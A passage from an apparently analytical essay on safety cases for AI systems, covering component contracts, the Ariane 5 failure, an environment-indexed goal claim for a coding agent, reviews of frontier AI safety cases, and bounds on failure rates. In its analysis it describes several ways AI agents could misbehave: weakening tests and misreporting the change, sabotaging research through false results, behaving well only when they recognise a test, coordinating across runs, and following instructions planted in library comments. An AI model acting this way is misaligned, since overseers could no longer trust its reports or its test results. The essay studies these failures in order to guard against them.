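Contracts are useful because engineers can combine them. Suppose the angle sensor has the contract (A₁, G₁), where A₁ is that its supply voltage stays between 9 and 16 volts and G₁ is that its readings are accurate to 0.02 radians. The positioning software has the contract (A₂, G₂), where A₂ is that the readings are accurate to 0.02 radians and G₂ is that the arm stops within 0.04 radians of the right place. (For simplicity, assume that its other conditions hold.) The argument for the two together is:

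1. The machine keeps the voltage between 9 and 16 volts, so A₁ is true.
2. The sensor satisfies its contract, so G₁ is true.
3. G₁ implies A₂.
4. The software satisfies its contract, so G₂ is true.

The pair therefore has the contract (A₁, G₁ and G₂), and its user only has to check the voltage. If we put back the condition on the mechanism that moves the arm, that condition becomes part of the pair's assumption, because the sensor can't guarantee it.

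Suppose the manufacturer switches to a cheaper sensor that is accurate only to 0.03 radians. The new sensor and the software each satisfy their own contracts, and both suppliers have test reports to prove it. But step 3 is false, and the arm could stop as much as 0.05 radians from the right place. It may still stop within 0.04 radians nearly every time, but nobody has an argument that it will. Neither supplier can find this gap by testing its own product, because someone has to compare one product's guarantee with the other's assumption.

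The argument can also fail because it is circular. If the sensor is accurate only while the arm moves smoothly, and the arm moves smoothly only while the sensor is accurate, each guarantee depends on the other, and both could fail together. An engineer would have to show separately that both conditions hold at the start and that neither component can be the first to fail.

### Context and assumptions in safety cases

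A contract covers a component, but a safety case has to show that the whole system is acceptably safe. Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which arrows connect each claim, called a "goal", to the smaller claims and evidence that support it. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which defines the notation, draws partly on Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis at the University of York.

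Two elements of the notation deal with conditions. The first, the context element, gives the setting of a claim or explains its terms. For example, Šljivo and colleagues attach a note to the claim "the system is acceptably safe", defining "acceptably safe" as having no single point of failure. SCSC's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021) allows a context element to be either a statement, such as who the contractors are, or a reference to a document, such as a description of the system's design. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, a related standard, follows a 2014 proposal by Patrick Graydon and uses context only to explain how to interpret a phrase in the argument.

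An assumption element is an oval with the letter A beside it. It contains a statement that the argument relies on but that the author has intentionally left unsubstantiated, according to a guide to the notation from fortiss, a German research institute.

Whether an operating limit is treated as context or as an assumption can matter. Take the statement "the bus runs only when there is less than 2.5 mm of rain per hour". If it is context for the claim "the bus is safe", the claim doesn't cover a bus running in heavier rain. If it is an assumption, it is a prediction that the operator will keep the bus in the depot when rain exceeds that limit, and the argument fails if the operator doesn't. A developer who treats the limit only as context may give readers the impression that someone is enforcing it.

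The notation requires authors to show their assumptions, but it doesn't require anyone to confirm them. It still helps reviewers, who can see an oval with no evidence beneath it and ask who is responsible for checking that assumption.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The European and French space agencies appointed an independent board of inquiry. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the accident to software that had worked well on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

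The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's movements and sends its orientation to the main computer. One routine aligned the system before lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the countdown could resume after a late hold without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. The feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

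The routine calculated the horizontal bias, a number that depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the conversion failed. The computer then shut down, as its specification required after any such error.

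The rocket carried a backup, but it ran the same software and had failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds earlier. The designers were thinking of random hardware faults, which seldom affect two units at once. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data. It swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

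In contract terms, the software's guarantee of correct data assumed that the horizontal bias would fit in 16 bits while the alignment routine ran. That assumption held for Ariane 4's trajectory but not for Ariane 5's.

The engineers had checked every operation that might cause an error of this kind and found seven variables at risk. They protected four, but left three unprotected to save computing capacity, because they believed that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. They were wrong about one of the three, the horizontal bias. The project partners had jointly agreed to leave these variables unprotected, but the source code did not give their reasons, and Lions concludes that the assumption was effectively hidden from outside reviewers.

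The partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification. The specification therefore contained neither the largest value the software could handle nor the trajectory needed to work out what value to expect. Several groups could still have discovered the mismatch.

| Who could have checked | How | Why the check failed to happen or missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
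| The supplier | A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 accelerations | The specification did not include the trajectory |
| The partners who accepted the system | The same test, as a condition of acceptance | They relied on the same specification |
| The engineers who simulated whole flights | Connecting the real inertial reference systems to the simulation | In 1992 the project decided to use software models instead, partly because it considered the real systems fully qualified |
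| The reviewers | Comparing the software's limits with the new flight | They did not fully analyse the limits or notice that the tests were inadequate |

Lions thinks the supplier's test would have exposed the problem. He also thinks every critical device should come with a "declaration of limitation" listing the restrictions on its use. The report also recommends identifying the software's implicit assumptions, checking them against the restrictions on the equipment, and including the trajectory in specifications and tests.

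Programmers disagreed about what would have prevented the Ariane 5 crash. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Put it in the contract*, used the crash to argue for design by contract. Eachus (1997), in *Papers on the Ariane-5 crash and Design by Contract*, quotes Jézéquel's claim that a team fully committed to the method would have written down this particular assumption, making it a stated limit on where anyone could reuse the system. Ken Garlington, a persistent critic, read Jézéquel and Meyer's article as recommending the method, together with Meyer's programming language Eiffel, as the remedy for the fault. Jézéquel replied that the article's aims were much more modest.

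A written limit would have helped, but only if someone had compared it with Ariane 5's trajectory. The partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the specification, so it isn't clear that anyone would have.

### Why AI goals are harder

The Ariane accident is a good example of behaviour dependence. The software had the same dispositions on both rockets, but only Ariane 5 triggered the one that caused the accident. More flights on Ariane 4 would not have revealed it. Testing the equipment under harsher physical conditions than Ariane 5 was likely to produce did not reveal it either, because those tests left out Ariane 5's trajectory. A verifier could make the same mistake by testing an AI model in many ways but never with the permissions or instructions that a customer will give it.

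AI has a similar division of labour, because the developer of a general-purpose model, like the supplier of a component, doesn't know everywhere it will be used. McDermid and colleagues observe that the safety frameworks of leading AI developers focus more on what a model can do than on where people use it. They find this unsurprising for such a general technology. If it is hard to analyse every use of an electric motor, it must be much harder for a language model.

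Operating conditions are harder to specify for AI systems than in these other industries. Rain, voltage and horizontal velocity have units, and an engineer can usually say in advance that they matter. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether an instruction comes from someone entitled to give it, or of how much a task resembles the cases that taught a model to misbehave. Dubiński and colleagues' model gave harmful answers more often when a question mentioned fishing, a condition few people would have thought to list.

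Physical quantities also make it easier to generalise from tests. If a bus drives safely in dry weather and in 2.5 mm of rain per hour, it will probably manage in 1 mm. Prompts can't be ordered this way, and a prompt "between" two safe ones may not be safe.

The Ariane engineers could also find every conversion in the software that might fail, although they didn't make full use of this advantage. No one can go through the weights of a large neural network and produce a reliable list of the inputs that would make it pursue the wrong goal. An inertial reference system also can't tell when it is being tested, so simulated accelerations would have shown how it would behave in flight.

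Automated vehicles also have to deal with people, and ISO acknowledges that road users can be unpredictable, so the contrast isn't absolute. But the developer of an automated bus can include cyclists in the bus's operating domain without saying what the cyclists want. If goals have wide content, a claim about an AI system's goal may have to mention what its users want from it. For example, a contract for Dennett's coin machine might guarantee that it accepts only genuine money, on the assumption that every coin with the right measurements is genuine. To check that assumption in Panama, an inspector would have to measure coins and also ask the owner which coins the machine was now meant to accept.

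## How would an AI safety case state the environments it covers?

An inspector who has asked the coin machine's owner which coins it should accept still has to write the answer down so that somebody else can check it. For an AI system, the written claim would need to cover the system, its goal, its environments, how often it may depart from the goal, and when the claim lapses. No published safety case seems to put all of this into a single claim about a system's goal, but safety engineers and AI researchers already use most of the parts separately. Combined, they give a form like this:

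*In environment class E, system S pursues goal G, according to standard I. It departs from G in at most a fraction r of cases, with confidence c. The claim lapses if any of the conditions L occurs.*

### The parts of the claim

S includes both the model's weights and its *scaffolding*, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory. Because the system prompt can give a model a different goal, two installations with the same weights but different prompts should count as different systems. If training history helps determine what a goal is for, the description of S also needs to cite the training records.

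Suppose G is "to make the changes that engineers ask for". In most tasks, an agent whose only goal is to make the automated tests pass will act the same way as an agent with goal G, just as the CoinRun agent acted like a coin-seeking agent when the coin was at the end of the level. So the standard I has to explain how to tell G from similar goals. It could list some rival goals and require that G explain the agent's actions better than any of them. It also has to specify what the words in G refer to, such as whether "the main branch" is the one in a test copy or in live use.

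The environment class E has entries for users, tasks, tools, permissions, information, other agents, oversight and time period. Tools and permissions are separate because an agent may have a tool for deleting files but permission to use it in only one folder. Information means everything the agent reads, since even a passing mention of fishing can matter. Oversight is included because a system may behave well only when it expects someone to check its work.

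If a claim leaves out an entry, it covers every possibility under that heading, as with rainfall in ISO's rules for automated vehicles. A claim that doesn't mention who writes the agent's instructions covers instructions from anyone, including an attacker. Leaving entries out therefore makes a claim harder to support, although the shorter claim may look more modest.

The rate r is how often the system may depart from G, and the confidence c is how sure we are that it doesn't depart more often than that. The claim also needs a unit, such as a task, an action or a year, and a description of the mix of cases. If one task in a thousand involves security, an agent that mishandles every security task and nothing else has a departure rate of only 0.1 per cent. A separate limit for each kind of task would expose this failure.

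A lapse condition in L can void the claim even in the settings that E lists. For example, if the developer discovers that the test tasks were in the training data, the claim lapses everywhere. Giving the agent the password to a live server only puts that run outside E, where the claim never applied.

### A coding agent in a company's repositories

A firm might want an AI agent to work on its software. The firm keeps its code in *repositories*, which are folders that record every change. An engineer writes a *ticket* asking for a change, the agent prepares it on a separate branch, and somebody reviews it before merging it into the main code. The firm could claim that "our coding agent is aligned with our goals and safe to use on our code". The table compares this claim with an environment-indexed version, whose details are invented.

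| Part | Vague version | Environment-indexed version |
|---|---|---|
| System | "Our coding agent" | A model with a fixed set of weights, version 4.2 of the scaffolding, version 17 of the system prompt, and no memory between tasks |
| Goal | "Aligned with our goals" | To make the change that the ticket asks for and report truthfully what it changed and tested |
| Standard | Missing | This goal explains the agent's logged actions better than three rivals: getting the tests to pass by any means, closing tickets quickly, and avoiding reviewers' objections. Technical terms have the meanings in the firm's engineering handbook |
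| Users | Missing | The firm's 60 engineers |
| Tasks | "Our code" | Bug fixes, new tests, tidying code and updating libraries, in 40 listed repositories that contain no login or payment code |
| Tools and permissions | Missing | It can read the 40 repositories, edit its own branch and run tests on a machine without internet access. It cannot merge changes or read passwords |
| Information | Missing | Tickets from the 60 engineers, the files in the repositories, and a saved copy of the libraries' documentation |
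| Other agents | Missing | One automated reviewer, version 2.3 |
| Oversight | Missing | An engineer reviews every change before merging it, and the firm logs every command |
| Period | Missing | 1 November 2026 to 31 January 2027 |
| Rate and confidence | "Safe" | Departures in at most 1 task in 1,000 overall and 1 in 100 for each of the four kinds of task, each with 95 per cent confidence |
| Lapse | Missing | Any change to the system or the automated reviewer, a departure that causes an outage, or evidence that the agent recognised the tests |

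A departure here is an action that serves one of the rival goals at the expense of the stated one, such as weakening a test until it passes and not reporting the change. An engineer who finds a departure can count it against the indexed claim. It is much less clear whether a departure would refute the vague claim, because the firm could always reply that the agent is still broadly aligned.

Writing out the entries can also reveal problems. The information entry covers tickets, which only employees write, but also repositories, which contain libraries that strangers wrote. A comment in one of those libraries could be an instruction aimed at AI agents. The firm would have to test the agent on repositories with comments like that, or stop giving it library code to read, which would prevent it from updating libraries.

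The next table divides the argument needed to support the indexed claim into subclaims. For each one, it gives a *defeater*, meaning something that would undermine the subclaim if it were true.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The system in use is the one the firm tested | A comparison of the weights, scaffolding and prompt with the tested versions at every start | The supplier updates the model without changing its name |
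| The agent runs only in the stated environments | Permission records, and an attempt to reach the internet from the test machine | Someone has connected the machine by mistake |
| In the tests, the stated goal explains the agent's actions better than the rivals | 3,000 test tasks without a departure, including at least 300 of each kind | The agent has a fourth goal that nobody listed, and no test task distinguishes it from the stated one |
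| The agent behaves the same way on real tickets | Test tasks copied from old tickets, in the same mix as current ones | The agent can tell old tickets from new ones |
| The goal's words refer to what the firm means by them | Interviews with the engineers, and a comparison of tickets with the resulting changes | Two teams use "release" for different things |
| Departures at the tolerated rate would not cause unacceptable harm | An analysis of what a bad change could do, and a record of how often reviewers catch one | A single bad change in a shared library could stop the whole service |

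If the true rate of departures were 1 in 1,000, the agent would have only about a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 independent tasks without one. The content of the tasks matters as much as their number. Some should contain a test that the agent can pass only by weakening it, some should offer a quick fix that hides a fault without repairing it, and some should require the agent to report its own mistake. Without such tasks, even a perfect score wouldn't distinguish the stated goal from the alternatives.

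The last subclaim is easy to forget because it isn't about the agent's goal. An agent could have the right goal 999 times in 1,000 and still be too dangerous to use if one departure could bring down the firm's service.

HAZOP studies, which engineers use to find defeaters, may help here. Engineers go through the parts of a system with a list of guidewords, which McDermid and colleagues give as omission, commission, too much and other than. For the coding agent, "omission" might suggest a reviewer who approves changes without reading them, and "commission" an engineer who pastes a password into a ticket. "Too much" might suggest two hundred proposed changes in one morning. McDermid and colleagues consider extending the method to general-purpose AI an open research problem.

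### What existing safety cases specify

The standard definitions of a safety case mention the environment. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* limits the argument to one training or deployment setting. It also quotes the Ministry of Defence's older definition, which refers to a given application in a given environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists scope as one of the four components of a safety case, alongside objectives, arguments and evidence.

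They illustrate this with an imaginary model. Anyone with a free account can use it, and an AI assistant flags violations of the usage policy to staff. The risk is unacceptable if the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people reaches one in ten million per year. The case allows for a year of improvements in prompting and scaffolding and a certain amount of extra training. The developer has to write a new case once the model exceeds these allowances. This example has most of the parts of an indexed claim, but it doesn't attribute a goal to the model. Its argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries.

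That argument stops working once models are capable enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a case that a system capable of serious harm won't cause it. The system does AI research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The developers train it through debates, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge, trained to imitate human judgement, decides who wins. If honest answers are the best strategy and training finds that strategy, the system should be honest most of the time.

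A safety case would describe the environments in detail. For example, one copy of the system answers developers' questions but can't run code. Another copy works in a datacentre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers reset the datacentre after each run. The questions are about AI research and don't depend on value judgements.

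The claim about the system's character is that it is honest, meaning that it gives incorrect answers in at most a fraction ε of cases. This is a standard for interpreting the system, but a very behavioural one, since it counts even a sincere mistake as dishonest. For safety purposes, Buhl and colleagues treat each error as if the system had chosen it to do as much damage as possible.

Buhl and colleagues also address *distribution shift*, meaning a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets later. In their proposal, the developers continue to hold debates about every answer and action during deployment, and retrain the system at regular intervals. They claim that this limits the damage the system can do before the next correction, not that the system will stay honest when its situation changes. If a single decision can lose at most ρ, and the developers retrain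 the system after every k decisions, the loss between retrainings is at most ρk. With a limit of £500 per decision and retraining after every 100 decisions, that is £50,000. But if one decision could cost a billion pounds, even retraining after every decision would be too late, so they restrict the argument to low-stakes settings.

This affects how the claim should describe the system. The coding agent's claim lapses if its weights change. The research agent's weights change all the time, so a claim about it has to cover a training procedure. One defeater that Buhl and colleagues list is that the system may become more capable during deployment and so need fewer bad actions to succeed at sabotage.

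A limit on the average error rate can still allow a run in which every action is an error. Suppose each run involves 2,000 actions and ε is 0.001. The limit then allows an average of two errors per run, which may be harmless. But over 1,000 runs it allows 2,000 errors, and all of them could occur in a single run. Separate limits for each run would rule this out. Buhl and colleagues see a related danger that copies of the same system might coordinate across runs without communicating. They conclude that current techniques don't yet make the argument strong.

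Other agents are the easiest part of the environment to underestimate. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) had groups of three AI agents play a game in which they shared 12 units of resources and had to contribute enough of them to a common fund. If they fell short, a rule determined who was eliminated. Chen ran 33,924 games across five rules, seven models, and 228 combinations of resources and targets. For every model, changing only the rule changed the average share of agents eliminated by at least 22 percentage points.

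No rule was safest for all the models. Removing the richest agent after a failed round was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro, which lost 9 per cent of its agents, but the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5, which lost 58 per cent. The prompt's wording also affected the results. In single-round games between GPT-5.1 agents under a rule that removed the poorest agent after a failed round, the poorest agent was removed in 81 per cent of games when the prompt said that the poorest would lose, and in 22 per cent when the prompt left that sentence out, although the rule was the same. The game is very artificial, but these results are a good reason for an indexed claim to name the other agents' versions and the rules they work under, as well as their number.

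Chen builds these details into a template for safety cases. The template certifies a set of rules, written Φ(c, P), for a measured context *c* and a population of models *P* that must stay the same as in the tests. The rates of group failure and exploitation must stay below stated limits, and the operator must repeat the certification after changing the model, prompt, rule or *orchestration* (how the agents are organised). Apart from the goal, the template covers nearly everything in the indexed form. Chen leaves the goal out deliberately, because the hazard arises from the rule's interaction with the models and "not because of any agent's objective".

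Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 and its *Risk Report* (February 2026) both have a section headed "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". The first half is a claim about goals that specifies no environment, and the second half implies that behaviour depends on the setting. A claim indexed to environments would replace "limited" with a rate and "context-dependent" with a list of contexts.

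The reports specify which models they cover. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models that Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025, and rated the risk that misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has rules on the scope, timing and external review of these reports.

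It is still easy to claim too much. Three days after releasing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that some passages covered only risks from failures similar to those it had found in this model, not all future alignment risks. It also clarified that its testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A claim that listed its oversight as "the company monitors every agent" would not have applied to them.

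| Source | System | Goal | Environments | Rate | Lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, definition | An AI system | None | A particular training or deployment context | None | None |
| Buhl and colleagues, 2024 example | Size, training and safeguards | None | Anyone with a free account, under automated monitoring | Less than 10⁻⁷ per year for 1,000 deaths | The model exceeds the allowances for improvement |
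| Buhl and colleagues, 2025 sketch | A system that training keeps changing | Honesty, meaning correct answers | AI research questions, an offline datacentre and regular resets | ε, with no figure | Defeaters, but no separate list |
| Chen | A fixed population of models | None, deliberately | Resources, target, rule and other agents | Limits on group failure and exploitation, for the operator to set | A change of model, prompt, orchestration or rule |
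| Anthropic, sabotage and risk reports | Named models | No dangerous coherent misaligned goals | Contexts in which misalignment is limited | "Very low, but not fully negligible" in the 2025 pilot | New reports for new models |

All these cases concern systems that already exist or that their authors imagine as finished. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers write safety cases before training runs. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had given two reasons to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training: the Hugging Face break-in and the possibility that the company's next model would have critical cyber capabilities.

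A safety case of this kind can state most of the environment class precisely, because the developer builds the training environments and decides what they connect to. But the system doesn't exist yet, so the safety case has to describe it by its training plan, and the developer can't tell from the plan which goal the system will end up with. The developer could argue from the goals of an earlier version, or leave the goal out and argue that the training environment would contain the system whatever its goal. The second argument seems more realistic, but it needs proof that the containment works, which was missing when Anthropic's models reached real companies.

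### When a justification stops holding

Regulation already calls for one part of the claim, the lapse conditions. Developers can follow the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign it and develop the most capable models must explain why a model's systemic risks are acceptable and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

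OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) publicly summarizes how the company meets the code and a similar Californian law. The framework repeats the commitment to document these conditions, and also commits OpenAI to updating its report on a model if there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the basis for accepting the risks. Its examples are further training that changes what the model can do, riskier uses or integrations, and a serious incident.

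Further training changes S in the indexed claim, and a new use or integration may take the system outside E. But a serious incident can happen without either change, and it may show that the claim was false from the start.

OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model will be out within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. The capability exception is a weak point for claims about goals. Suppose customers spend half a year connecting an unchanged model to their payment systems. The six-monthly check wouldn't require an update, although the model now works in environments that nobody tested. The rule about riskier uses should still lead to an update, but only if OpenAI notices the change.

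The word "foreseeable" is another limit. A developer can foresee that customers will give an agent more permissions, but could hardly have foreseen that a model would give worse advice to people who mention the sea. An indexed claim, by contrast, excludes everything outside E, whether or not anyone foresaw it. The drawback is that a very narrow E gives the customer a claim that seldom applies.

### Models without a single context

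The coding agent was an easy case because one firm uses it for a few kinds of task, but the developer of the underlying model may have millions of customers. Safety engineers and AI developers disagree about how much anyone can say about the safety of such a model by itself.

McDermid and colleagues call assessing a model by itself "upstream" safety and assessing a particular use "downstream" safety. They observe that upstream tests sometimes find that *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, succeed in tens of per cent of attempts. Downstream engineers may aim for less than one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation. McDermid and colleagues point out that the importance of this gap depends on how people use the model. A jailbreak could kill someone if the model controls a chemical plant, but would only be a nuisance if it led an assistant to write a rude poem.

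They make the same point about distribution shift. To find out whether moving a self-driving vehicle from France to Germany is dangerous, an engineer has to ask whether the road signs differ, and whether signs that look alike have the same meaning and size. The engineer can't answer these questions from a general warning that shifts can cause failures.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a different complaint in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, though Habli is also one of McDermid's co-authors. They think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method. In aviation, a safety case follows a system from the start of its development until it goes out of service. Engineers justify calling an engine safe by pointing to the design decisions that make failure unlikely, and a test such as firing birds into it is one step among many. Feakins and colleagues argue that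 AI safety cases mostly begin after the developer has built the model, and then present it as safe because nobody has found a problem.

They also object that some of these cases attach test results to a claim without an argument for why the results support it. The coding agent's case would have this fault if it included 3,000 successful tests but no explanation of how the test tasks resembled real ones.

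Developers reply that a general-purpose model has no single context to assess. Buhl and colleagues (2024) use "operational context" broadly and expect that it will often mean widespread deployment, in which many people use the system in open-ended ways. A developer's list of every task would be incomplete from the first day of deployment. Some dangers also aren't specific to any one use. McDermid and colleagues themselves give the example of someone stealing a model's weights, which could matter far beyond any one application.

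This is a reasonable position for claims about capability. If a model can't design a dangerous virus with the best tools and the most skilful prompts available, it probably can't do so with worse ones, so one demanding test can cover many contexts. The claim will still go out of date as tools and prompts improve. OpenAI therefore treats a one-off measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what people may get it to do.

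For goals, no setting is so demanding that a model with a good goal there must have a good goal everywhere else. The fishing questions that one of Dubiński and colleagues' models failed were no harder, in any ordinary sense, than the general questions it passed. A developer can call a model incapable of something without knowing where customers will use it, but has much less reason to call it well-intentioned without knowing that.

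Feakins and colleagues' point about development matters particularly for goals. The developer, unlike the firm with the coding agent, can search the training data for narrow groups of harmful examples. The developer may also know which training tasks rewarded the model for passing faulty tests. Only someone who kept records during training has that evidence, and it would help them choose much better test tasks.

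The comparison with engines is limited because an engineer can usually calculate why a thicker blade is less likely to break, but nobody can calculate which goals a model will get from a given mixture of training data. A safety case for a model therefore has to rely more on tests. The debate sketch partly addresses this problem, since its main evidence would be a proof about what the training rewards. But the proof would cover only the best strategies in the debate, and Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to show that training has found them.

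McDermid and colleagues favour a modular safety case, with separate arguments for the general-purpose model, a version adapted to a particular purpose, and the whole system in use. In the coding example, the developer would supply the training records, the version number and a claim about the model's goal over a broad class of coding work. Like the supplier of a car component, it would also list its assumptions, for example that no agent can merge its own changes. The firm would then supply the entries for users, repositories, permissions and oversight, and run its own tests wherever its environment went beyond the developer's.

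The safety case is weakest where its modules connect, because some of the assumptions linking them are hard to check. The firm can check whether its agent can merge changes, but it can't easily check an assumption such as "the tickets resemble those in our tests", because the tests may be secret and there is no agreed measure of resemblance. The developer can't check it either without reading the firm's tickets.

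Regulators have a similar problem with risks outside their own industries. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, for example, would be responsible for an AI system that plans ships' voyages, but McDermid and colleagues note that the agency has neither the legal powers nor the capacity to deal with risks outside shipping. They suggest that national AI regulators concentrate on general-purpose models and advise industry regulators, which would in turn report problems that might affect other industries. If a voyage planner skipped required steps whenever a port was congested, the maritime agency might be the first to find out, and hospitals using the same model for scheduling would need to know.

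## How far do test results carry over to deployment?

Suppose the coding agent from the last section completes its 3,000 test tasks without departing from its goal. The firm would like to conclude that the agent will seldom depart from it on real tickets, but how strongly the results support that conclusion depends on how the real tickets differ from the test tasks. Engineers who measure software reliability have long faced this problem.

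### Operational profiles

A fault in a program causes a failure only when someone uses the program in a way that triggers it, so the failure rate depends on how people use the program. Reliability engineers describe this use with an *operational profile*, a list of everything the program does and how often it does each thing. In an example from Musa (1999), faxes make up 15 per cent of a telephone system's work. If the system failed on one fax in a hundred and never on anything else, its failure rate would be 0.15 per cent. At an office where faxes made up 60 per cent of the work, it would be 0.6 per cent.

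Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that when engineers speak of a program's reliability, they mean its reliability in a particular environment. An operating system, for example, can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way, with the methods of the time, to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because nobody knew how to measure the stress an environment puts on software.

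Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, give a partial answer for programs whose uses fall into distinct classes. Their method needs only the number of tests in each class and each class's share of real use.

### From 0.1 per cent to 3 per cent

Let *q* be the probability that the coding agent fails on a task from the test mix, where a failure is any departure from its goal. The probability of *N* runs without a failure is (1 − q)ᴺ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *q* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

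(1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ ln 20 / 3000 ≈ 0.001.

The firm can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the agent fails on at most about 0.1 per cent of tasks like those in the test.

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. In Bishop and Povyakalo's main example, a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, they normally are, because engineers reset the computer after each shutdown and so every test starts from the same state. The programme for the Sizewell B power station in Britain simulated 5,000 emergencies to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The coding agent has no memory between tasks, which helps keep its runs independent. But if the testers wrote 30 variations on each of 100 old tickets, an agent that handled one variation correctly would probably handle the other 29 too. In the worst case the firm has only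 100 independent tests, and the bound is about 3 per cent even if every other assumption holds.

The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every failure. They can easily see whether a reactor has shut down, but a coding agent's failure may be one false sentence in a long report. If the testers catch only half of the failures, the probability of detecting one in each run is *q*/2, and the bound doubles to 0.2 per cent.

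So far the bound applies only to the test mix. IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems, assumes that real use has the same mix as the tests, but the firm can't count on that. Let p̂ᵢ be the share of the tests that involve situation *i*, pᵢ its share of real tickets, and qᵢ the agent's failure rate in that situation. If no situation is more than 20 times as common in deployment as in the tests, then

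Σ pᵢqᵢ ≤ 20 Σ p̂ᵢqᵢ ≤ 20 × 0.1% = 2%.

To see how the rate could get that high, suppose that 15 of the 3,000 test tasks (0.5 per cent) included a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and that 10 per cent of tickets in deployment are like this. Fifteen successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18 per cent on such tickets, which would be 1.8 per cent of all tickets. Bishop and Povyakalo describe the effect as a loss of relevant tests. When the mix changes by a factor of 20, the 3,000 tests count as only 150, and the upper limit on the failure rate is ln 20 / 150, or 2 per cent.

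The firm needs to know that 20 is a safe limit in every situation that the agent treats differently. If the testers count only bug fixes, new tests, tidying and library updates, they won't notice that faulty tests have become more common.

The formula also uses the same qᵢ for the tests and for deployment, so it assumes that the agent behaves the same way whenever it is in the same situation. Evaluation awareness can break this assumption. If an agent behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results put no upper limit on how often it will fail in deployment, however many tests it passes.

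Finally, suppose that another 1 per cent of real tickets are unlike anything in the tests, perhaps because they include screenshots. The firm has no evidence about these tickets, so it has to allow for the possibility that the agent fails on all of them:

2% + 1% × 100% = 3%.

The firm's evidence is consistent with anywhere from zero to 30,000 failures in a million tasks. The upper limit is not a prediction, but it is 30 times the figure the firm would get by applying the test result directly to deployment.

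With 60,000 clean runs of the same kind of test, the 2 per cent would shrink to 0.1 per cent, but the total would still be 1.1 per cent because of the screenshots. The firm would do better to write some tests with screenshots, or to send tickets that contain them to a person.

Even if the mix never changed, clean tests would support only modest claims. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no idea how reliable a program is. After the program has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the observer should give it a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of running for a further time *t* without failing. If we count tasks instead of hours, an observer who has seen 3,000 clean tests should give the coding agent an even chance of completing another 3,000 without a failure, but only a 0.3 per cent chance of completing a million. A developer who wants to claim much more than that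 needs other evidence, such as an argument from how the system was built.

### The domain adaptation bound

Researchers in machine learning have studied a similar problem for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Ben-David and colleagues consider a classifier *h* that gives yes-or-no answers. It has an error rate of ε_S(h) on a source domain, where labelled examples are available, and ε_T(h) on a target domain, where someone wants to use it. They prove that

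ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ.

The middle term, ½d, measures how much the inputs differ between the two domains. Any two classifiers of the type in question disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs, and ½d is the largest difference between those rates that any pair can produce. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), that any single classifier *h*\* of this type achieves on the two domains.

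The bound holds because *h* can be wrong on the target domain only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher there than on the source domain. On the source domain, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the time. Adding these error rates and ½d gives the bound.

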